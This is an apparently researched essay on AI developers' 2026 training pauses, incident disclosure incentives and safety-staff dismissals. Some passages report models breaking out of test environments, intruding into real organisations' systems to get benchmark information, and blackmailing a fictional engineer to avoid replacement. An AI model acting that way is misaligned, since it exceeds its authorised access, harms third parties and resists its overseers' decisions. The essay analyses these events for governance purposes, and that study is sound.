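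In June 2026, Anthropic called for preparations for a joint pause. According to a summary by Fudan University, its report argued that a developer pausing alone would achieve much less than a joint pause because competitors would keep advancing. A joint pause would need leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check that the others had stopped. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. The magazine's article, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, also notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public days earlier. Giansiracusa's two objections are connected, because a company that expects its rivals to refuse can offer to pause if they pause too, get some credit for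 the offer and carry on as before.

On 28 July, employees of several leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures at first, including those of chief executives and chief scientists (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). A day later it had more than 1,200 (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and by early August it had 1,324, according to Willison.

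The letter's signatories asked for the ability to slow down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks this should be uncontroversial, since companies and governments will not be able to coordinate later unless they prepare. The letter also refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, which is unusually broad testimony that people inside the companies saw a disadvantage in slowing down alone. But competitive pressure could as easily mean the risk of losing customers or influence over how the technology develops as the risk of being blamed. Signing was also fairly safe, because more than a thousand colleagues also signed, some of them very senior.

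According to Nolan, Amodei's November proposals include a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, roughly a sixth to a quarter as long. The difference could reflect the competitive disadvantage of waiting alone, although a company might also start with a short trial to learn how to run a longer one.

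Some critics think even a joint pause among American companies would be too short. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international agreement. On this view, a pause by one side could help bring about a joint one. The payoffs in the table do not include any effect of one side's pause on what the other side does. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by the United States and China, with verification at its center because the parties do not trust each other.

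Acting together also carries a legal risk. On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California (TechSpot, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money. They argue that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with him (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

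The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. If they win, a unilateral pause will be the easiest kind to defend in court, although it is the hardest to defend to investors. They also cite *Pacing the Frontier*, a public letter to the government, as evidence that the coordination began in July, so even a letter of that kind can become a liability. Whatever the court decides, the companies will have to pay lawyers and hand over documents, which gives executives another reason to avoid discussing a joint pause. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate such discussions, or at least enable them.

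A pause required by law would avoid much of this, because executives could tell investors that they had no choice. Johnson reports that Amodei would let a federal centre decide when a pause is necessary. The blame would then fall on the centre's officials, who might start to swing between too much caution and too little, as Tetlock and Mellers describe intelligence agencies doing.

### Blame or evidence

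The pauses of 2026 have two plausible explanations. Developers may have paused because the incidents made pausing easier to defend than continuing. After the Hugging Face incident, a developer that kept training and then had another accident would have had to explain why it ignored the warning. Or developers may have paused because the incidents and test results gave them new evidence about the risk and made pausing the better choice.

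Developers risked blame for pausing as well as for continuing. Lawmakers and experts were urging them to slow down, but President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reports. OpenAI also had to consider its own researchers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that even more of them would have left without the August pause. After OpenAI paused, Anthropic defended its own decision to continue and waited more than three months before announcing a delay, which a simple account of herding would not predict.

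An incident usually changes both the evidence about risk and the blame a developer faces, so a pause that follows one could be a response to either. The September pause is more useful for telling them apart because it came in two steps. OpenAI's argument that its training was safe had assumed that the model could not reach the internet, and on 20 September that assumption turned out to be false. The company stopped the affected run, apparently before outsiders knew about the failure, which looks like a response to evidence. It extended the pause to its other advanced models days later, within hours of disclosing the incidents on government websites. Engineers may have needed those days to discover that other runs had the same weakness, or executives may have decided that they could not be seen to continue.

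Three other features could help to separate the explanations.

| Pause | Length | Did the developer set the condition beforehand? | Did it come before any scandal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Yes for Astra, but not for the other models | No |
| OpenAI, September | At most 11 days | For the affected run, but not for the wider pause | No |
| Anthropic, November | At least six weeks | It named no published threshold | No incident prompted it, but it followed months of incidents and criticism |

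A condition set beforehand is good evidence because nobody can have written it in response to a later scandal. OpenAI's framework had already set one for "Critical" models, so its treatment of Astra fits the second explanation best. The company still had to judge whether Astra had crossed the threshold, and people might be quicker to conclude that they "cannot rule out" this a few weeks after a scandal. Continuing would also have been very embarrassing because the rule was public, so fear of blame and concern about the risk were both reasons to pause, as the designers of a safety framework would want.

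Anthropic's delay is harder to classify. Its position in August concerned the models it had then, and the next generation may well need stricter safeguards, so the delay does not contradict that position. But Anthropic did not tie the delay to a published threshold, and it could have been under pressure even without an incident. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

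A delay before any scandal would be more convincing evidence. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. Anthropic delayed a release rather than pausing training, and the account is Amodei's own, but it suggests that the company did not need a scandal to accept a costly delay. OpenAI similarly withheld the full version of GPT-2 for months in 2019. According to Fortune, however, it had not paused development for safety reasons before the summer of 2026. This is only weak evidence against OpenAI, because it had not previously had a model that might be "Critical", and a developer may pause without announcing it.

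The simplest way to judge a pause seems to be its length, since a longer pause sets the company back more. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the setback also depends on what else the company had planned. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the later stages of training them, as it would have done anyway. Someone replied that an insider would probably expose such a blatant pretence.

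A short pause can also be right. Suppose a fault in a training system creates a 4% chance of a harm of 200 units, and each week of repairs halves the remaining risk. The first week reduces the expected harm by 4 units, the second by 2 and the third by 1. If each week of delay causes a loss of 1.5 units, the developer should stop for two weeks. A developer that only wants to report that it has paused might stop for one week, and a developer that fears angry critics might stop for four. An outsider who knows only how long each developer paused cannot tell which of them made the right decision.

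During OpenAI's September pause, the agents discovered real weaknesses, so the pause did more than show concern. They also found a security flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many other organisations use, and its maintainers have since released corrected versions, according to Reuters. A developer that uses a pause to search for faults can point to some of the benefits afterwards, which makes the pause easier to defend. OpenAI could strengthen its case by publishing how many new flaws the agents found each day. If they had almost stopped finding any by 1 October, the company had a good reason to resume, but if they were still finding several a day, it probably resumed too soon.

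## Decisions to disclose an incident

The pauses of 2026 followed a series of incidents, several of which became public only because a developer reported them. Economists have studied why companies might voluntarily disclose bad news and when they will withhold it.

### When silence is bad news

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, a company cannot gain by hiding what it knows about its product. Suppose every AI developer has had between 0 and 10 serious incidents, with each number equally likely, and can prove how many. If they all stayed silent, customers would assume 5, the average. Developers with fewer than 5 would therefore publish their numbers. Customers would then know that the silent ones had at least 5 and would assume 7.5, so developers with 5, 6 or 7 would publish too. This continues until only developers with 10 incidents stay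 silent, and customers can infer that a silent developer has had 10.

Economists call this unravelling. It depends on customers knowing that the developer has the information, and in 1985 Ronald Dye showed what happens when they don't. Suppose only half the developers have checked their records, and the other half cannot prove that they haven't. Customers then can't tell whether a silent developer is hiding something or hasn't looked. In this version, developers that have checked and found up to 5 incidents publish, and those that found 6 or more keep quiet. Customers assume that a silent developer has had about 5.9 incidents, which is fewer than any developer that is hiding its count has had. If 90% of developers have checked, those that found 6 or 7 incidents also publish, and customers assume that the developers still silent have had about 7.8.

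AI developers resemble the companies in Dye's model more than those in Grossman's and Milgrom's. They keep enormous records of what their models do, and outsiders rarely know how much of them anyone has read. If outsiders become convinced that a developer has checked its records, its silence looks worse.

### Disclosing, hiding or never looking

Unravelling also depends on disclosure doing no harm to the company beyond the bad news itself. In practice, a company that discloses an incident has to deal with journalists, lawyers and worried customers. Suppose this does a developer 10 units of harm. If it keeps quiet, there is a 20% chance that the story gets out, which would do 40 units of harm because of the added blame for concealment. The expected harm from silence is 8 units, so the developer keeps quiet.

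Then a rival discloses a similar incident. A second announcement is less shocking, so the harm to the developer from disclosing falls to 4. But reporters now know what to ask about, and the chance of exposure rises to 50%. The expected harm from staying silent is 20, so the developer discloses.

A developer can also avoid finding out about an incident. People usually blame a company less for an incident it never knew about than for one it hid, so suppose that the blame from exposure is only 15 if nobody had looked for the incident.

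| Expected cost to the developer | Before the rival's disclosure | After the rival's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the incident and disclose it | 10 | 4 |
| Look for the incident and hide it | 0.2 × 40 = 8 | 0.5 × 40 = 20 |
| Never look | 0.2 × 15 = 3 | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 |

At first, the developer loses least by never looking. After the rival's announcement, it loses least by looking and disclosing. If the developer had already known about its incident, either the smaller loss from disclosure or the higher chance of exposure would have been enough to make disclosure the better option. A developer that has not looked needs both changes. If only the loss from disclosure had fallen, looking and disclosing would lead to a loss of 4, compared with 3 for never looking. If only the chance of exposure had risen, the loss would be 10 for looking and disclosing and 7.5 for never looking.

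A developer also has less reason to search its records when they may not contain an incident. If there is a 10% chance that they contain one, searching and disclosing saves an average of only 0.35 units, even after the rival's announcement, and the effort of a thorough search could easily outweigh that saving.

These harms fall on the developer alone. Disclosure can help the incident's victims, who may not know it happened, and other developers, who can check whether the same thing has happened to them. Since the developer gets few of these benefits, it may keep quiet even when disclosure would be better overall.

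### Four companies and one testing vendor

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Several OpenAI models had first escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown security flaw. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that one agent entered an outside system because that system held information about the benchmark the agent was trying to solve.

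This led Anthropic to search its own tests for similar incidents, as it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its staff began on 23 July and reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. By the next day they had found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. In the most serious, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. It made contact with two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

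All three incidents had a different cause from OpenAI's. They happened in tests by Irregular, a company that developers hire to measure their models' hacking ability. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies in a simulation. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In one test, the fictional company shared its name with a real website.

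OpenAI and Meta soon disclosed that their own models had entered real systems during Irregular's tests. Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had done so too, entering three companies' systems in May. Google confirmed the incidents only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A developer that had checked a random thousand runs would have had a 4% chance of finding any of the six. If it found none, it could have reported that in good faith. Even Anthropic's much larger search missed an incident from January, which its staff noticed in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe.

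Anthropic also had to correct its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Anthropic said that wanting to disclose the incidents quickly had limited its first analysis.

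A company that discloses an incident quickly may later have to admit that its first account was wrong and be criticised a second time. A cautious communications department might decide it is safer to wait until the investigation is complete. But other developers would spend the weeks of the investigation running the same tests without knowing about the problem.

### What the vendor published

In August, Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, and argued that the public disclosures all concerned the same underlying issue and were not "materially separate incidents". Irregular gave no total, saying only that models had attacked the real website in "a handful of cases".

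Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that incidents with the same cause can still be separate incidents. He told The Record that nothing in Irregular's account was "falsifiable by an outside reader". The Record's article, *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, contrasted that account with a report the UK's AI Security Institute had published earlier that month about unauthorised activity in its own tests. The institute had named the models, counted the incidents and promised an independent review.

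Unlike the institute, which is part of the British government, Irregular depends on developers for its income. A full count would have embarrassed both Irregular and its customers. Irregular said it had timed its account to follow its customers' public comments "out of respect for their respective processes". A vendor that reported its customers' incidents before they did would probably lose some of those customers.

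A vendor also gives a developer someone to share the blame with. OpenAI attributed its incidents in Irregular's tests to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and Meta blamed a misconfigured test. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, but it also stressed that its models had not broken out. Axios corrected its story to clarify that the models had not "escaped". Readers are likely to find access left open by mistake less alarming than an escape, so the wording could greatly affect a company's reputation.

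### Google's silence

Google said the incidents had caused no damage and that it did not consider the behaviour misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). It also believed it did not have to disclose the incidents publicly, The Irish Times reported in *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google had made sure the three companies knew, and said Gemini had stopped each time after identifying its target as real.

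These arguments are reasonable up to a point. The victims could repair their systems once they knew. By August the problem with Irregular's tests was public, so an announcement from Google would have given other developers less new information than OpenAI's or Anthropic's had.

Google's judgement that its model was not misaligned is hard to accept without evidence. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in July, then changed its mind after studying the records more closely. Anthropic's internal research model, like Gemini, had stopped when it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic reran parts of that test, the model usually carried on, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Google has not published a comparable analysis.

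Silence also made Google look better than its rivals. Thubron (2026), in *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests*, joked that Google might have been "feeling a bit superior" while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were in the news. In Dye's terms, outsiders could not tell whether Google had anything to report. When the story came out, Google had to answer for its silence as well as the incidents, and Thubron accused it in the headline of keeping the incidents quiet "for months".

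The accounts of when Google found out are hard to reconcile. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified all the "relevant labs" in late July, and The Irish Times also dates Google's notification to the end of that month. Yet in August Irregular said that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google had not made any. Irregular may not have counted Google as relevant, or it may have worded its account carelessly. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) states that Irregular informed all four developers in late July, but Anthropic says that it informed Irregular. If Google was notified in late July, it kept quiet for about seven weeks.

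### Copying, discovery or fear of exposure

Anthropic confirmed that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted its search. It seems to have learned from OpenAI that such incidents could happen, which is a good reason to check. The order of events resembles the herding that the economic models predict, but Anthropic had no private evidence to ignore, because it did not know about its incidents until it looked.

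After finding the incidents, Anthropic had to decide whether to publish them. The decision was easier because OpenAI had already published its own report. Anthropic commended that report and then listed four ways in which its own incidents were different, including that it had found them itself and that its most recent model had stopped. OpenAI had no earlier disclosure to compare itself with. This kind of advantage reduces the penalty from 10 to 4 in the example.

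Exposure also became more likely after Anthropic named Irregular, because any journalist could then ask which other developers used it. OpenAI and Meta would then have had good reason to disclose even if nobody would have blamed them less for being one of several developers with an incident.

Google's behaviour is harder to explain as herding. By late August three rivals had disclosed almost identical incidents, so Google was unlikely to find a time when disclosure would draw less blame. Its silence makes more sense if it thought exposure was unlikely, or if it valued being seen as the only large developer without an incident. It may also have believed the incidents were too minor to announce.

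Developers may also have disclosed the incidents because the law required it, but none cited a law when explaining its public announcement. In August, The Record found that neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had told regulators. They may have reported the incidents confidentially.

These incidents would have been a poor advertisement for the power of Anthropic's models, although some people suspect AI developers of publicising alarming behaviour for that purpose. Anthropic said that its models had used basic techniques, and Irregular said that most leading models could easily have broken into the real website. Anthropic may still have gained a reputation for candour, and people there may well have considered that benefit.

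### The blackmail test

Anthropic had already learned what can happen to a company that publishes bad news first, from releasing Claude Opus 4 with a long safety report in May 2025. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that a new model would soon replace it and revealing that the engineer replacing it was having an affair. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few options besides blackmail and accepting its replacement. Even when the emails implied that the new model shared its values, Claude threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs.

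The blackmail made headlines around the world, and some readers missed that the company, the engineer and the affair were invented. Some critics thought the scenario was too contrived to reveal anything, and others considered it a publicity stunt. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic more broadly of pursuing a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering".

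In June 2025 Anthropic published a follow-up study that used a similar test on 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. Anthropic had therefore taken the criticism for behaviour that was common across the industry, while rivals that had never run the test had nothing to disclose and received almost no blame.

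This was a test result, not an incident, since nobody was harmed. Anthropic published similar results later despite the backlash, which suggests that it either cared about informing people or thought openness was good for business. The episode is more useful for understanding what another developer might have learned by watching. A safety team that proposes a test that could make its company look bad has to persuade managers that the company won't be the only one in the news.

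### Reporting a user to the police

OpenAI faced a different kind of disclosure decision in June 2025, when its systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in British Columbia whose messages described gun violence. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that about a dozen employees discussed the account and that some urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the user but did not contact the police, because it saw no credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in and around the town of Tumbler Ridge, most of them at a school.

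OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting. The *Journal*'s report appeared later that month, and within a week the company told the Canadian government it had changed its threshold for reporting accounts. A user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time before OpenAI would consider the danger imminent. The company said it would have reported the account under the new rules. Sam Altman apologised to the town in April.

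Calling the original decision indefensible risks both outcome bias and hindsight bias. OpenAI had worried about users' privacy and about the distress an unexpected police visit can cause a young person and their family. Its threshold for disclosure was also close to the conventional one, since American law allows, but does not require, a company to disclose a user's messages in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury.

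Whether the threshold was too high depends on figures that OpenAI has not published. Suppose one in 1,000 accounts it bans for violent content belongs to a future attacker, and the police would stop one in five of the attackers reported to them. Reporting all 1,000 accounts would then prevent 0.2 attacks on average and cause 999 needless police visits. Reporting them would be the better policy if an attack did more than about 5,000 times as much harm as a needless visit, which seems very likely for a mass shooting. If only one account in 100,000 belonged to an attacker, an attack would have to do more than about 500,000 times as much harm, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it does.

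The case is unusually informative because OpenAI employees disagreed about whether to report before anyone knew the outcome. Some thought reporting was right, so the company's critics are not relying on hindsight alone. But the decision not to report would count as defensive only if the leaders who made it privately agreed with those employees, and there is no evidence that they did.

The shooting also reversed which choice was easier to defend. Before it, the most visible mistake would have been sending the police to a harmless teenager's home. Now it would be ignoring another killer, so a reviewer who is unsure about an account has a strong personal reason to report it. The new threshold may well be better than the old one. But if it is too low, the harm will be spread among people who receive unnecessary police visits, and few of them will want to talk to a journalist. OpenAI could make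 that harm easier to see by publishing how many users it reports and how often the police find a real threat.

### What the reporting rules change

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law to require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will add a similar requirement in January 2027. The table compares these laws with the EU's code of practice and OpenAI's own disclosure framework.

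| Rule | What the developer must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Mainly incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | California's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act | Incidents defined along similar lines | New York State | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm, serious cybersecurity breaches and disruption of critical infrastructure | EU and national authorities | 2 to 15 days |
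| OpenAI's framework | Model misbehaviour that its own teams select | The public | 6 or 12 business days; longer for complex cases |

The incidents in Irregular's tests probably fell outside SB 53, because nobody died or was injured and the models did not try to deceive their developers. The European category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits them better, but it is unclear whether that category covers a test of an unreleased model. Meta has not signed the code, but it still has a more general duty under the EU's AI Act to report serious incidents.

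The government rules make disclosure less damaging to a developer because reports go to officials and not to the press. In the earlier example, if a confidential report does the developer 2 units of harm instead of 10, looking for incidents and reporting them harms it less than never looking (3 units), even before any rival has disclosed an incident. But unlike NASA, which cannot punish the pilots who report to it, the officials who receive a developer's report may pass it to someone who can sue or fine the company. Other developers also learn little from a confidential report unless the authorities pass on the lesson. Anthropic might never have searched its records in July if OpenAI had told only a regulator.

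The rules also give developers more reason not to hide a known incident. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The largest developers can easily afford that, so they may worry more about the embarrassment of breaking a safety law. The penalty does less to encourage developers to look for incidents, because the 15-day reporting deadline runs only from when they discover one. The European code also asks developers to have methods for finding serious incidents.

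OpenAI's framework could make it easier for the company to speak to the public. Journalists may pay less attention to a routine report than to a sudden confession, and a fixed deadline protects employees who insist on publishing, since they can point to the rule. Regular reports also show that the company is looking for problems, so a long gap would make people suspicious. But OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, so it could release minor ones regularly and leave out a serious one. Anthropic is also setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what to report and when. If an incident later leaked, outsiders could use such criteria to judge whether it should have been reported.

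Outside auditors could reduce a developer's freedom to choose whether to disclose an incident. On 3 December 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know exactly what the standards require.

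An auditor who reads a developer's records makes it hard for the developer to avoid looking for incidents, but this alone does not make disclosure less damaging to the developer. In the example before the rival's announcement, a developer that has to look will compare 10 for disclosing with 8 for hiding, and will hide what it finds. The audit would then lead the developer to conceal an incident it would otherwise not have known about. To prevent this, the auditor would have to be free to tell a regulator or the public, and the developer would have to be unable to replace an auditor who did. Irregular's deference to its customers shows how difficult that is when the company being examined pays the auditor.

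Anthropic's arrangement with METR meets part of this standard. METR can examine records from outside the period of the known incidents, and Anthropic lets its employees share confidential information with the investigators. But the first agreement lasts only eight weeks, and both sides have to agree to extend it.

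## What staff and former staff report

Outsiders can wrongly infer fear from a company decision that looks defensive, or fail to notice fear that staff do feel, so researchers have to ask staff whether blame reaches them individually. Social scientists have interviewed technology workers about the risks of objecting, but most of those interviewed worked on fairness, privacy and similar problems rather than on the dangers of the most advanced AI models.

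### Objecting before a launch

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports on 25 interviews, most of them with people responsible for AI ethics at technology companies. The smallest company had about 6,000 employees, so none of them was OpenAI or Anthropic, which were much smaller at the time.

Product teams usually welcomed the ethics workers' advice until it threatened a launch date. Companies judged employees by measures such as revenue and monthly users, so anyone who delayed a launch to fix an ethical problem risked missing a target and losing out on a promotion. A former engineer said sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. Another interviewee said being "very loud about putting more brakes on it" was risky. A third had left the company where he started the AI ethics work. He had realised that if a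 problem came to light around a launch, he would be the one to find it and would have to act as a whistle-blower without protection.

An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to look for proof that the company would lose more by leaving its platform unchanged than by slowing it down to prevent harm. He never saw proof that was concrete enough, so the company carried on as before. It could easily measure a fall in engagement, but not the harm it had prevented. OpenAI's expert testers had the same difficulty in 2025, when the A/B results were good and their only contrary evidence was a vague unease.

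Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021) and found that companies often acted on concerns about their AI systems only under outside pressure, for instance from the press. This suggests that visible harm can make an objection easier to raise.

*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) describes an engineer who raised concerns on two projects and got opposite responses. On the first, he reported a possible fault in a simulation of construction cranes. There had been several well-known crane accidents, so his company investigated thoroughly and found a data-entry error. On the other, he warned that rounding off map coordinates would wrongly deny people insurance. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. Hardly anyone would have traced a refused insurance policy to a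 rounding rule. But publicity may not be the only reason for the different responses, because the client had asked for the rounding rule, while nobody had wanted the error in the crane simulation.

Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 of them, but they recruited people who already had ethical concerns, so their results cannot show how common such threats are. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the sample may leave out the most frightened. It may also overrepresent people with a grievance, if they were keener to talk.

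In a 2024 survey of 421 software developers, more than half said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). But people can regret a project without having been afraid to object to it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

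OpenAI defended its firing of three safety researchers by saying that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons for the firings (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

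The three dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, and had told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' written reasoning readable so that humans can monitor it. He says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and he believes the company fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

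Each side could be partly right. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's oversight bodies, says that during the investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time". A researcher working under unfinished rules could share something in good faith that the company later considered a breach. Outsiders cannot judge the dispute without the details.

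Whoever is right, colleagues who do not know what is allowed have a reason to avoid anything that might not be. Suppose a researcher has 100 files that would help an outside evaluator, and the company would object to sharing five of them, but the researcher cannot tell which. If one mistake could lead to dismissal, the researcher's safest choice is to send none, and the evaluator loses 95 files that the company would have let them see. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would reduce this problem even if the dismissals were justified.

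The former employees also wrote that their old colleagues had become afraid to speak. They had left the company and could not observe this themselves, and they had an interest in saying it. METR is better placed to judge because it could notice whether OpenAI's staff now take longer to answer its questions or refer more of those questions to lawyers.

### Punishment for dissent and blame for results

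Neither side says OpenAI dismissed the three because one of their decisions turned out badly. Punishing people for objecting or for sharing confidential information is different from blaming them for a bad result.

| | Punishment for dissent or disclosure | Blame for a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Someone objects or shares information | People trace harm, or a costly delay, to someone's decision |
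| Timing | Can come immediately, even if the objector is later proved right | Comes only once people know the result |
| Safest behaviour | Keep quiet and follow instructions | Do what others do and keep a record of the reasons |

Fear of being blamed for harm and fear of annoying managers both usually favour conventional choices, but they can also conflict. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a 4% chance of causing serious harm. If they say nothing and the harm occurs, they will receive 20 units of blame, so the expected blame for silence is 0.8 units. A written objection would protect them from all blame but would certainly annoy their managers, which is as bad for them as 1 unit of blame, so they keep quiet. If the blame for harm rose to 50 units, the expected blame for silence would be 2 units, and they would object.

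With blame at 20, the evaluator objects only if the chance of harm is above 5%, and with blame at 50, only if it is above 2%. In the first worked example, holding a model back was the right choice when the chance of harm was above 2.5%. Blame of 40 would therefore lead this evaluator to object at the right point. Higher blame would lead them to object to some models that the company ought to release, and an evaluator who feared only blame for harm would object to every model.

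The testimony gives much stronger evidence of punishment for dissent than of blame for results. The engineer whose manager threatened to fire him had objected to a feature before it did any harm. None of the people quoted here describes being punished for approving a product that later hurt someone. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* warned that an ethicist could become a scapegoat if a product did not launch. That would be blame for a delay, and the warning was about the role in general, not a reported case.

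Staff accounts are not enough to conclude that blame for results is rare. Few releases have caused serious harm that people can trace to them, so few employees could have been blamed for it. People who approved a harmful product also have strong reasons not to discuss it with a researcher.

### Who joins and who leaves

Some companies may not need to frighten staff into accepting risks. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a forum essay, describes several ways a company could take risks that its staff would reject if they understood them. One is selective hiring. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and applicants' estimates of that chance vary around the true figure with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If only those who estimate it below 5% are willing to join, the company recruits from about 16% of applicants, and all of its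 staff believe the project is safe enough. Nobody makes a defensive decision, because nobody thinks another option is better, so an anonymous survey would find no conflict between what staff believe and what they do.

The essay also describes a coordination problem. If a company replaces anyone who refuses a task, a lone refusal achieves little, even if every employee would prefer the company to stop. One engineer in Widder and colleagues' survey turned down a contract on ethical grounds, learned that the company had hired someone else, and wondered whether it would have been better to accept the work and do it badly.

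The essay presents these only as possibilities. An OpenAI employee who replied to it before the 2026 dismissals thought selective hiring was "very real", because many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join. In this employee's experience, people rarely lost their jobs for holding such views and more often left because they felt sidelined or stressed. The one arguable exception was Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 in disputed circumstances.

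The same employee said that safety research gets far more support if it also makes models more capable or prevents "some kind of embarrassing safety failure" in a current product. This is the most direct testimony that visible errors matter more inside a developer than invisible ones. But it concerns which work the company supports, not whether it releases a model. Preventing faults in a widely used product may also be a sensible priority.

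William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years, gives an example of dissent that succeeded. The first draft of the company's Preparedness Framework did not say whether OpenAI would release a model it knew to be "Critical". A senior executive asked whether staff might sometimes want to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release "High" or "Critical" models unless the company could reduce the risk, and OpenAI made that commitment. Saunders later lost trust in the company's leaders and resigned. By the time he described the episode in 2024, many and perhaps all of those who had spoken up no longer worked there.

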